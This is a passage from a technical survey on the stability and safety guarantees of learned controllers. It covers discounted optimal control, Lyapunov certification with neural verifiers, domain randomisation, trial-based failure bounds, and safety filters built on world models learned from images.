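| 0.5 | 0.144 | 1.056 |
| 0.588 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.281 | 0.919 |
| 0.9 | 0.426 | 0.774 |
| 1 | 0.488 | 0.712 |

The plant converges for any discount factor above 0.588. This threshold depends on both the plant and the cost function, and is 0.16 when the cost is x² + u².

Practitioners usually choose a discount factor around 0.99, but whether that gives a stable loop depends on the sampling rate, because the discount applies per step. Suppose the plant dx/dt = x + u has the cost x² + u² at each sample. At 50 samples a second, the optimal policy stabilizes the plant for any discount factor above 0.961. At 1,000 samples a second the threshold is 0.998, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the state grows by a factor of 2.4 every second under the optimal policy.

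With more than one state, a discounted policy can destabilise a plant that would settle by itself. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example. The loop is stable for discounts below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above that, so raising the discount a little can make a stable loop unstable.

If a small discount is unavoidable, the designer can look for a stabilising policy that has a slightly higher cost. On the example plant with a discount of 0.5, a gain of 0.25 gives a factor of 0.95 and a cost 8.5% above the optimum. De Brusse and colleagues provide ways to compute such gains for plants with many states.

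### How close to 1 the discount has to be

Let V(x) be the optimal discounted cost from state x. By definition it satisfies the Bellman equation, V(x) = cost now + γV(next x). Rearranging shows that V falls from one step to the next exactly when

cost now > (1 − γ) V(x)

If this holds at every state other than the target, V is a Lyapunov function and the loop is stable. On the example plant, the test is exact. On the two-state plant, the test requires a discount factor of at least 0.97, although 0.12 is enough. De Brusse and colleagues derive a weaker condition that lowers the requirement to 0.30.

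For nonlinear plants there is a similar condition. Suppose the optimal undiscounted cost from any state is at most B times the state's part of the current cost. Then V(x) is at most B times the cost now, and the inequality holds whenever

γ > 1 − 1/B

On the example plant, B is 6.86, so the condition holds for discounts above 0.854. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proved the original general result. Under its weakest assumptions, that result gives only practical stability, with the discount as the adjustable parameter. For systems with random disturbances, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a still weaker property, recurrence, which means roughly that the state keeps returning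 to a neighbourhood of the target.

Training on a simulator adds model error. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, assume a proportional error bound and combine everything into one condition for a policy that looks N steps ahead:

B(1 − γ) + B² exp(−N/B) + (a term for model error) < 1

The discount, the finite horizon and the model error each use up part of the same allowance of 1. Unlike earlier bounds, this bound on model error doesn't tighten indefinitely as the horizon grows. A discount below 1 doesn't always reduce robustness. In the pendulum example, a discount of 0.95 uses almost half of the allowance but also shrinks the model-error term, so the loop tolerates slightly more model error than it would without discounting.

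These theorems concern policies that are exactly optimal for the model, but a neural network trained to satisfy the Bellman equation might not find the right solution. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves that at most one solution of the continuous-time equation for discounted LQR gives a stable loop, and that none does if the discounting is too fast. For the example plant with the cost x² + u² and no discounting, the Riccati equation has a second root, p = −0.512. It also satisfies the equation, but it gives an unstable loop with a closed-loop factor of 2.46. In this case we can reject the root because it is negative and a sum of squares can't be.

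### Limits that hold only on average

A designer can also build limits into the training objective. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the usual objective and adds a budget for a second quantity:

expected sum of γᵗ c(x(t), u(t)) ≤ d

Here c might be 1 when the state is beyond a limit and 0 otherwise, and d is the budget. A common training method adds λc to the cost and raises λ while the measured total exceeds the budget. Schoellig and colleagues describe these limits as soft constraints.

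The budget restricts only an average, so policies that behave very differently can meet it. With no discounting and a budget of one violating step per run, a policy may break the limit once in every run, or for 100 steps in one run out of 100. Kushwaha and Biron's walking robot, which exceeded its speed limit on 2.4% of steps but in 80% of runs, would meet a budget of 5% of steps. Discounting loosens the budget further, because at a discount factor of 0.99 a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start.

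A very small violation budget also limits the probability that a run contains any violation. If the expected number of violating steps per run, without discounting, is at most 0.01, then at most 1% of runs can contain a violation. Engineers still have to run the finished policy many times to check that it meets the budget, and the result holds only for the plants and starting states in those runs. During training, the policy may exceed the budget unless a safety filter prevents it.

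### Policy gradient on a linear plant

Reinforcement learning provably finds the optimum in one well-known setting. Fazel and colleagues showed in 2018 that policy gradient methods converge to the best LQR controller if they start from a stabilising one, as *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (Toso, Ye and Anderson, 2025) recounts.

For the example plant with the cost x² + u², the total cost from x = 1 under the gain k is

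J(k) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²)

for k between 0.2 and 2.2. It goes to infinity at both ends and has a single flat point, at 0.794. With several states the cost is generally not a convex function of the gain, but on any set of stabilising gains with bounded cost it satisfies

|gradient of J|² ≥ μ (J − J*)

for some positive μ. The gradient can therefore vanish only at the optimum. The infinite cost at the edge also protects stability, because a method that takes small enough steps and always lowers the cost can't cross it. (How accurately anyone can estimate the gradient from noisy runs is a separate limit, discussed earlier.)

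Training needs a stabilising gain to start from, and for an unknown unstable plant, finding one can be as hard as the original problem. One solution is to start with a low discount and raise it in rounds. A problem with discount γ is equivalent to an undiscounted one in which the plant's coefficients are multiplied by √γ. With the cost x² + 10u² and a discount of 0.5, the example plant's coefficient becomes 0.85, so a gain of zero is a valid start. Training then leads to a gain of 0.144, which still doesn't stabilise the real plant but has a finite cost for every discount below 0.897. A second round with a discount of 0.85 can therefore start from that gain, and its optimum gives a closed-loop factor of 0.81, which stabilises the real plant.

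The earlier version of this method needs data in proportion to the square of the number of states. Toso and colleagues first learn which directions of the state are unstable and then train a policy for those alone, so this part of the data requirement grows with the square of the number of unstable directions instead. For a plant with 1,000 states and three unstable directions, it falls by a factor of about 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

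None of this carries over to deep networks. The inequality above fails even for a linear network with two layers, u = −w₂w₁x. The gradient with respect to w₁ contains the factor w₂, and the gradient with respect to w₂ contains the factor w₁, so both vanish at w₁ = w₂ = 0. With the cost x² + u² and a discount of 0.6, the cost at that point is 7.35, against an optimum of 1.73. Training from a random start would escape this particular point, but nobody has shown that training a large nonlinear network ends near the best policy.

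Deep reinforcement learning also loses the protection that an infinite cost provides at the edge of stability. With a discount factor γ, the cost becomes infinite only when the closed-loop factor reaches 1/√γ, so a training step can make a stable policy unstable without any jump in the objective. The training curve alone therefore doesn't show whether the final policy is stable. In Schoellig and colleagues' cart-pole example, performance sometimes got worse during training, partly because the method deliberately tries random inputs.

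### Looking for a Lyapunov function afterwards

A trained policy is an ordinary function of the state, so an engineer can try to prove its stability without considering how it was trained. The proof requires a Lyapunov function, which must decrease at every step. Many reinforcement-learning methods already produce a candidate, the network that estimates the policy's future cost, but this estimate may not decrease at every step because future costs are discounted.

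Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, repair it in two ways. They add a second network to the cost estimate, and they allow V to rise temporarily. For some number of steps M, the condition is

(1/M) × (σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x)

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the weights σᵢ are non-negative with an average of at least 1. To see why this helps, take a loop with two states in which the next x₁ is 2x₂ and the next x₂ is 0.3x₁. From (0, 1) the squared distance to the target goes from 1 to 4 and then to 0.36. The ordinary condition fails with this V, but every second step shrinks the state to 0.6 of its size, so the weights 0 and 2 prove stability.

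For the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with the cost x² + u², the optimal policy is stable for discount factors above 1/3. An earlier method could certify stability only above 0.809. Looking two steps ahead lowers that threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it close to 1/3. In experiments, the multi-step method also certified policies that standard algorithms had trained on simulated benchmark tasks.

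A network trained this way satisfies the condition at the states in its training data. Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* that the method is appealing because it makes stability a condition on single states, so training can sample states instead of simulating long runs. But the condition must also hold at every state between those samples, and a verifier has to check this.

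### What a verifier does

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, for control. The engineer supplies the policy, the Lyapunov function V and a model of the plant, and the program computes a guaranteed lower bound on V(x) − V(next x) over a box of states. If the bound is positive, V decreases throughout the box. If not, the program splits the box and repeats the computation on each part.

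A crude version of this check can be done by hand. Let V = |x| and u = −0.794x on the example plant. For states from 0.5 to 1, 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and u lies between −0.794 and −0.397, so the next state is at most 0.803. The check is inconclusive because this bound is above 0.5, the smallest state in the interval. If the interval is split at 0.75, the upper half passes, since its next state is at most 0.605. The lower half needs one more split because its bound is 0.503, still slightly above 0.5. The real program needs no split here because it tracks how u depends on x, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

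The verifier can return yes, no or unknown. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), which uses the same verifier to find invariant sets for neural-network controllers, describes "unknown" as the result when the program reaches its time limit. An "unknown" result is not evidence for or against the policy.

The decrease in V goes to zero at the target, so it has no positive lower bound there. Engineers usually leave out a small region around the target or accept a small tolerance. The certificate then proves only that the state reaches that region, and the earlier test of the derivatives has to establish convergence inside it.

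Some verifiers use the structure of the network. A Lyapunov network V with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, is linear on each of many polyhedral regions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all these regions and checks them in parallel. Showing that V is positive requires only its values at the regions' corners, and showing that V decreases requires a bound on the plant's motion in one fixed direction per region. In one example, an eight-neuron candidate divides the plane into 16 regions, and the check finds violations in ten of them. The program adds these counterexamples to the training data and repeats the process until none remain. The plant in this example is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function, which is a good reason to use a network.

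They also prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The maximum number of regions grows quickly with the state dimension. One hidden layer of 80 neurons can divide a two-dimensional state space into at most 3,241 regions, a four-dimensional one into 1.7 million and a six-dimensional one into 326 million. *Hyperlyve* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, reports 1,519 seconds to verify an 80-neuron Lyapunov network, while α,β-CROWN reached its time limit without a result. Policies for walking robots often have dozens of states and thousands of neurons.

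### The certificate belongs to the model

The proof applies to the equations the engineer supplies. Yarbrough and colleagues say they certify the exact dynamics, by which they mean those equations rather than a piecewise-linear approximation. Li and colleagues allow the plant model to be a learned network.

In the earlier example, the input term is u in the model and 3u in the plant. With a gain of 0.794, a verifier would correctly prove that |x| in the model shrinks by 59.4% at every step, from any state. In the plant, |x| would grow by 18% a step. More computation would not reveal the error, because it is in the model given to the verifier.

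The first of two ways to close the gap is to require a larger decrease on the model, as in the transfer argument. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, 2022) does this for a learned model, a neural-network controller and a neural Lyapunov function. Its margin uses the nearest-sample error bound described earlier, and it assumes that the plant's Lipschitz constant and its linearisation at the target are known. The paper demonstrates the method on an oscillator, a pendulum and a unicycle following a path.

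The verifier can also vary the plant. If the true input strength m may be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the engineer adds m as an extra variable with that range. The closed-loop factor then lies between −0.39 and 0.80, and the check passes for every such plant. Each uncertain parameter adds a dimension to the search space, so this works only for a handful of them. Jimenez Rodriguez's thesis includes a certified controller for a planar Segway that keeps its state within a set even if an adversary changes each parameter by up to 2%.

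### Bounding each neuron

An older approach ignores the exact shape of the network. The hyperbolic tangent, a common activation function, satisfies

tanh(v) × (v − tanh(v)) ≥ 0

so its output is always between 0 and 1 times its input. Engineers call this a sector bound. It turns the network into a linear system with uncertain gains, one per neuron, to which they can apply the small-gain theorem or search for a quadratic Lyapunov function that works for all allowed gains. The search is a convex problem called a semidefinite program.

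Suppose the policy for the example plant is u = −tanh(x). The analysis fails globally because the full sector includes a gain of 0, which doesn't stabilise the plant. This failure is correct, since the input never exceeds 1 and can't hold any state beyond 5. But for |x| up to 1, tanh(x) is at least 0.76 times x, so the closed-loop factor lies between 0.20 and 0.44, which proves stability on that interval. By the same calculation, if the model error is at most c|x|, the loop remains stable for any c below 0.56.

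The weakness is that the analysis lets each neuron's gain vary independently. The policy u = −(10 tanh(x) − 9 tanh(x)) is still −tanh(x), but if the two terms can have different gains between 0.76 and 1, their combined gain ranges from −1.4 to 3.1 and the proof fails. Trained networks contain many such cancellations. The semidefinite program also grows with every neuron, and Li and colleagues name poor scaling as the main drawback of this family of methods.

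### The case for randomised simulators

Most people who train policies for robots compute no certificate, and they have good arguments for this. A walking robot's feet strike the ground, slip and stick, which breaks the smoothness assumptions behind most proofs. A simulator can reproduce these effects, and a simulated fall does no damage. The theoretical conditions can also be much stricter than necessary. On the example plant with the cost x² + 10u², a predictive controller with a three-step horizon already stabilises the plant, while the general condition above requires at least 27 steps.

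Some controllers have worked well in practice without a stability proof. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, note that the process industries used predictive control successfully for years before anyone worked out its stability theory, by choosing long horizons. In 2023 Swift, a racing drone with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, also without a stability proof.

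The main tool for transferring a policy from simulator to robot is domain randomisation, described earlier for linear plants. A policy that works on thousands of simulated robots with different masses and friction has a fair chance of working on the real one. For linear plants, the average cost is infinite if the policy destabilises a noticeable share of them, so those plants necessarily affect training.

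Discounting removes this safeguard. Suppose 95% of the simulated plants have the coefficient 1.2 and 5% have 1.3, the cost is x² + 10u² and the discount is 0.7. Policies trained separately for each kind of plant would both be stable. The single gain with the lowest average cost is 0.291. With this gain, the state is multiplied at each step by 0.909 on the common plants and by 1.009 on the rare ones. The rare plants therefore diverge, but so slowly that their divergence adds little to the average cost.

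Song and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a policy to move a simulated peg until it touched a surface. Training introduced oscillation and drift in less than half a percent of the test results, so these instabilities are easy to overlook. They mattered more when the policy faced new conditions or the network was larger. Adding a stability constraint prevented them, and giving the network the accumulated error, which a classical integral controller also uses, improved the returns tenfold. Song and colleagues leave open how common the problem is.

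Robust design and randomisation treat extreme combinations of parameters differently. If ten parameters vary independently, the chance that a random plant has all ten in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. Training will almost never include such a plant, while a worst-case design has to stabilise it and gives up performance on all other plants to do so. Leaving it out of training is reasonable if the ranges and the independence are realistic, because the real robot is then just as unlikely to be in that state. But the parameters may not be independent, since worn bearings, a weak battery and a heavy load can easily occur together.

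Neither method protects against an effect that nobody thought to include. With a gain of 0.794, the example plant is stable for every input strength between 0.5 and 2. But if the input arrives two steps late, the loop diverges even at the nominal strength, and a designer who randomised only the input strength would have no warning of this.

### Comparisons with predictive control

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) is still the most informative hardware comparison. It tested a learned policy against optimal controllers, including predictive control, on the same racing drone. The learned policy was faster and reached 108 kilometres per hour. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning having a better objective. It could reward progress through the gates directly, whereas the optimal controllers split the task into planning a path and following it, which limited how they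 could react when the drone left the path. Randomising the dynamics during training helped the learned policy handle model error.

This result provides little evidence about stability margins, and racing is a task where speed is worth some crashes. Predictive control also has the advantages that an engineer can change its limits without retraining and add terminal conditions to prove stability for the model. But a controller with a short horizon, like one trained with discounting, can fail to stabilize the plant. On the example plant with the cost x² + 10u², a controller that looks only two steps ahead multiplies the state by 1.09 at each step, so the state grows. The theory of Moldenhauer and colleagues covers both discounting and short horizons for that reason.

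An engineer can sometimes combine a learned policy with predictive control. In approximate predictive control, as Schoellig and colleagues call it, a network learns to imitate a predictive controller. The network runs much faster than the controller, and the engineer can treat its imitation error as a disturbance. If the control input the network chooses is always within 0.05 of the original controller's −0.794x, the example plant ends up within 0.084 of the target. Schoellig and colleagues count only a few applications on real hardware so far.

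### What a thousand successful trials prove

If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/N. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. One failure in 1,000 trials raises it to 0.47%.

Whether a 0.3% failure rate is acceptable depends on what a trial is. If each trial is a delivery drone flight, that rate would allow three crashes a day at 1,000 flights a day. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the engineer needs three million trials without a failure.

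The bound holds only for one fixed policy under the conditions of the test. Trials in a simulator limit failures only in that simulator. Trials on one robot in one laboratory aren't independent draws from the places where customers will use it, and neither are consecutive steps of a single run. Jimenez Rodriguez reports more than three thousand hops by a hopping robot across stairs, ramps and narrow bridges. This is impressive evidence, but the hops aren't independent, because each begins where the last one ended. Selecting one policy from several after testing also weakens the bound. If a team tests 20 policies 1,000 times each and keeps one that never failed, its safe bound is 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

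A failure rate averaged over randomised simulations also doesn't show how failures are distributed among robots, which matters to someone buying only one. A rate of 0.3% could mean that every robot fails about once in 330 runs, or that about one robot in 330 fails every time.

Trials can also be too short to reveal instability. The optimal but unstable policy introduced earlier multiplies the state by 1.056 at each step. If a run counts as successful when the state stays below 1 for 50 steps, any number of trials starting within 0.05 of the target would all pass without disturbances, because the state reaches at most 0.76. By step 100, the state in the same runs could reach 11.5. Logging whether the state is still growing at the end of each run would have exposed the fault in the first trial.

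## Judging controllers that plan in world models learned from images

An engineer has to know a plant's state to check whether that state is still growing. A robot that works from camera images may not measure the state directly. Schoellig and colleagues note that many learning-based methods assume a measured state, and they describe problems without one as particularly challenging. A common approach for robots with cameras is to learn a world model and plan in it.

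A world model for control has two main parts. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, the encoding, often a few hundred long. A predictor takes z and an action (reinforcement learning's term for an input) and outputs the next encoding. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final encoding is close to the encoding of a goal image. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again, as in model predictive control. The cross-entropy method, a popular search procedure, draws hundreds of random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted final encodings are closest to the goal's, draws new sequences around them and repeats.

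World models differ mainly in how their encoders are trained. In the Dreamer line, which began in 2020, the encoder is trained to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, and a policy is trained on runs simulated by the world model. TD-MPC (2022) instead trains the encoder to predict rewards and future returns. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, require only that the next encoding be predictable. An encoder could meet that requirement by giving every image the same encoding, so a second term is added to the training loss to keep the encodings spread out. One such term, SIGReg, pushes them towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

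*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a JEPA and a policy together. The policy proposes plans, and gradient descent through the predictor refines them. Average success rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% when the goal was 100 steps away. Planning was also 32 times as fast. All the planning tests ran in simulation. Fu and colleagues report success rates and do not claim stability or constraint satisfaction.

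### A state that nobody chose

A Lyapunov proof uses a function that measures how far the plant's state is from its target. The coordinates of a learned encoding z can change from one training run to the next. An engineer can still define a Lyapunov function on z, but its decrease proves only that the encoding of the current image is getting closer to the encoding of the goal image.

Suppose a camera shows two quantities, the first of which is the state of the example plant:

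x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t)

If the encoder keeps only x₂, then z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + u(t) exactly, and the predictor makes no errors on any data. A controller that brings z to zero looks perfect in the model. But if x₁ starts at 0.01 and x₂ starts at zero, the controller applies no input, and after 30 steps x₁ has grown to 2.4 while z is still zero.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that an encoder can minimise both the prediction error and SIGReg in the standard JEPA objective while dropping every motion of the plant that doesn't die out by itself. A controller that receives only the encoding can stabilise a linear plant if and only if all these motions affect the encoding. Keeping them doesn't guarantee that a particular controller will work, since Abuduweili and Liu's 40 Koopman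 controllers failed on the plant even though their encodings contained the full physical state.

Toso and colleagues propose making the network reconstruct the actions from the first and last encodings of a short run. In the example above, a one-step run isn't enough, because an encoder that keeps only x₂ can still recover the action as u = z(t+1) − 0.5z(t). Over two steps, a single number can't determine two actions, so the encoder has to keep x₁ as well. They prove that, for linear plants, exact reconstruction over H steps preserves every direction that the inputs can reach in H steps. In simulations of a linearised cart-pole, the standard objective led to a controller that failed to stabilise the pole, and adding the reconstruction objective led to one that succeeded.

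### Errors without physical units

Every error bound so far has been in the units of the state. A prediction error of 0.01 in an encoding does not directly measure an error in the physical state. To convert it into a bound on the state error, an engineer would need a constant C such that any two physical states are at most C times as far apart as their encodings. No such constant exists if two different states share an encoding.

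An experiment by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, shows that a small error in a world model's encoding can correspond to a large physical difference. They simulated a ball in a maze with a movable block, and compared pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. Moving the block to another part of the maze changed the encoding by about 0.001% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes. A model with an error of 0.1% of that distance would look excellent, but its error would be a hundred times the change caused by moving the block.

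*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), an earlier paper by part of the same group, shows what a proof in the encoding can still guarantee about constraints. Its first example is a plant for which such a proof guarantees nothing. The encoder drops an unstable quantity whose effect on safety is unbounded, much like x₁ above. If |x₁| must stay below 1, starting values of 0 and 0.01 produce identical encodings and inputs, but the second run breaks the limit at step 26. No monitor that reads only encodings and inputs can tell the two runs apart, however well trained it is.

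If the dropped quantities die out by themselves, a guarantee can survive with a margin. Let h(x) be the true distance to the limit, negative in case of a violation. A barrier function that holds in the model then guarantees

h(x) ≥ −(Lε/α + D)

Here ε is the model error in the encoding, L is the steepest slope of the barrier function, and α is the rate at which the barrier condition lets the state approach the edge. D is the most that h can fall below a reference value among states with the same encoding, and the barrier must not overstate safety at the reference state. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, α = 0.5 and D = 0.3, the filter has to keep a margin of 0.4, and a perfect predictor would reduce it only to 0.3. In tests on learned cart-pole encoders, D indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the model error didn't. However, calculating D requires the true state, which the engineer doesn't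 have.

### How far the predicted return can be from the real one

Reinforcement learning researchers judge a policy by its return, the discounted sum of its rewards. The standard guarantee for a learned model, the simulation lemma, therefore bounds the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is γ, so no return exceeds 1/(1−γ). Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the model's and the plant's distributions of the next state. It is the smallest possible chance that the two next states differ if one draws them together as cleverly as possible. Write V(s) for the real return from state s and V̂(s) for the predicted one. The first reward is the same in both, so

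V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × (average of V − V̂ over the plant's next states) + γ × (average of V̂ over the plant's next states − average of V̂ over the model's)

The last bracket is at most ε/(1−γ) in size, because the two distributions differ in only a share ε of their probability and V̂ varies by at most 1/(1−γ). If G is the largest gap from any state, then G ≤ γG + γε/(1−γ), which gives

G ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

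*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version that has an extra factor of two but uses the average error along the policy's imagined runs instead of the worst-case error. The gap as a share of the largest possible return is γε/(1−γ), roughly ε times the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). The table shows this gap for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

| Discount | Effective horizon | Standard bound on the gap, as a share of the largest return | Tightest possible bound |
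|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 19% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 49% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

At a discount of 0.99, the standard bound rules out almost nothing, since the gap can never exceed 100%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the recursion overstates how errors compound. After t steps, the model and the plant still agree with a probability of at least (1−ε)ᵗ, and using this probability directly gives the bound in the last column, γε/(1−γ+γε). No analysis can improve on this bound without further assumptions. If a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of a permanent breakdown, the gap equals the bound. To keep the gap below 10% at a discount of 0.99, the model may be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

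According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this compounding is why some methods imagine fewer than ten steps at a time.

For a predictor that outputs a single next encoding, the bound is even less useful, because any error, however small, counts as a different state and makes ε equal to 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version based on the size of the error. It assumes that the slopes L_f of the dynamics and L_π of the policy satisfy γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1. For the example plant with the gain 0.794, L_f(1 + L_π) is 1.2 × 1.794 = 2.15, so the theorem applies only to discounts below 0.46. The real loop amplifies errors by at most 1.68, as before, even without discounting. The theorem uses only the sizes of the slopes, not their signs, so it can't account for the feedback cancelling the plant's growth. Classical analysis can, but it needs the physical coefficients,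 which an image encoder doesn't provide.

### Why a planner finds the model's errors

These bounds also require the error to be small on the plans the planner chooses, and a planner tends to choose plans for which the error is large. Suppose 300 candidate plans are equally good in reality, and the model's cost predictions have independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The true cost of the plan with the lowest predicted cost is then 2.9σ higher than predicted, on average, even though the model's prediction for each individual plan is unbiased.

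Rare model errors can mislead a planner even when the average error is low. If the model is badly overoptimistic about one plan in a thousand, its average error hardly changes, but a planner that tries 3,000 random plans has a 95% chance of including at least one such plan and will probably choose it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the search concentrating on action sequences with favourable errors. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the result to an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to fool a classifier. Further optimisation can make the chosen plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Boney and colleagues in which the real return fell as the planner kept optimising, while the predicted return stayed high.

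A low prediction error on recorded data therefore doesn't validate a planner. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that a planner needs to rank untried plans correctly, while training rewards accuracy on plans already carried out.

Some failures, though, come from the planner rather than the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) identifies failures that a better search would have avoided with the same model, cost function and computing budget. Its improved version of the cross-entropy method beat the released planner in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When a world model fails, it therefore makes sense to try a second planner before retraining the model.

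The usual defence is to keep plans close to the training data. LeWAM starts from actions that its learned policy proposes and adds a small penalty for moving far from them. This makes the model harder to exploit but gives no bound. Engineers can measure the problem by comparing the predicted encoding at the end of each executed segment with the encoding of the next image. If the prediction errors are clearly larger than on held-out recordings, the planner is probably exploiting the model. The comparison can't reveal errors in anything that the encoder drops.

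### Safety filters in the encoding

Safety filters for world models date mostly from 2025. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot to avoid failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling a bag of sweets. They trained a classifier l(z) on images that people had labelled as safe or failed. The filter uses the reachability recursion from earlier, with encodings in place of states and l(z) in place of the distance to the limit. A grid over hundreds of coordinates is impossible, so they approximated the solution, called the value function, with discounted reinforcement learning. The filter depends on a learned encoder, predictor, classifier and value function, and they acknowledge that it has no formal assurance.

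In simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. On a real robot arm with a deliberately poor policy, spills from a bag of sweets fell from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and three of those four lost a single sweet. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from 8% to 55%. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer, more papery material. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to those in training, but the predictor had never learned how they move.

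A filter can also miss a hazard because the model wrongly predicts a harmless future. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. They therefore trained an ensemble of predictors, and their filter treats strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid.

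In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, 41% failed without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter also overrode more actions (38% instead of 7%), and more runs timed out (8% instead of 1%). Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration, but all their calibration data came from familiar situations. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses a hazard.

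*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) comes closer to a classical proof by applying system level synthesis, described earlier for linear plants, to the learned predictor. It surrounds each plan with a tube, tightens the constraints by a calibrated model error and proves that the real encodings stay inside the tube with a chosen probability. The proof does not establish that the robot is safe whenever its encoding is inside the tube.

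### Hazards missing from the image or the encoding

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when a camera can't show the hazard. Their robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials. A third model, given only ordinary images but trained to predict the thermal ones too, succeeded every time. However, it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures, because it still couldn't measure the heat.

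In a second task, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused spills. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made that mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then calibrated both filters to let through about 12% of spills, and both let through 14%. Calibration made the camera-only filter safer but gave it no information about what was in the bottle, so it reached this rate by blocking most attempts to tip the bottle. It allowed the robot to tip an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

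The maze experiment involved a hazard that was in plain view. The block appeared in every image, but the world model's encoding had lost it. Mootz and colleagues built filters on three different encodings and calibrated each to accept about 2% of hazardous actions:

| | World model's own encoding | World model also trained on safety labels | Separate encoder trained only on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
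| Hazardous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazardous actions accepted when the block was the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Runs that reached a reachable goal | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |

All three filters met the 2% target overall, but the first accepted hazards involving blocks at more than seven times that rate. The guarantee covers only the average over all hazards, and most hazards involved walls, which the filter could infer from the ball's position. Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. Using a separate encoder did help, but it led to more contact with walls. The planner then reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The experiment used one simulated maze and one world model. The calibration data also came from random actions, so the 2%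 guarantee doesn't formally apply to actions a planner proposes.

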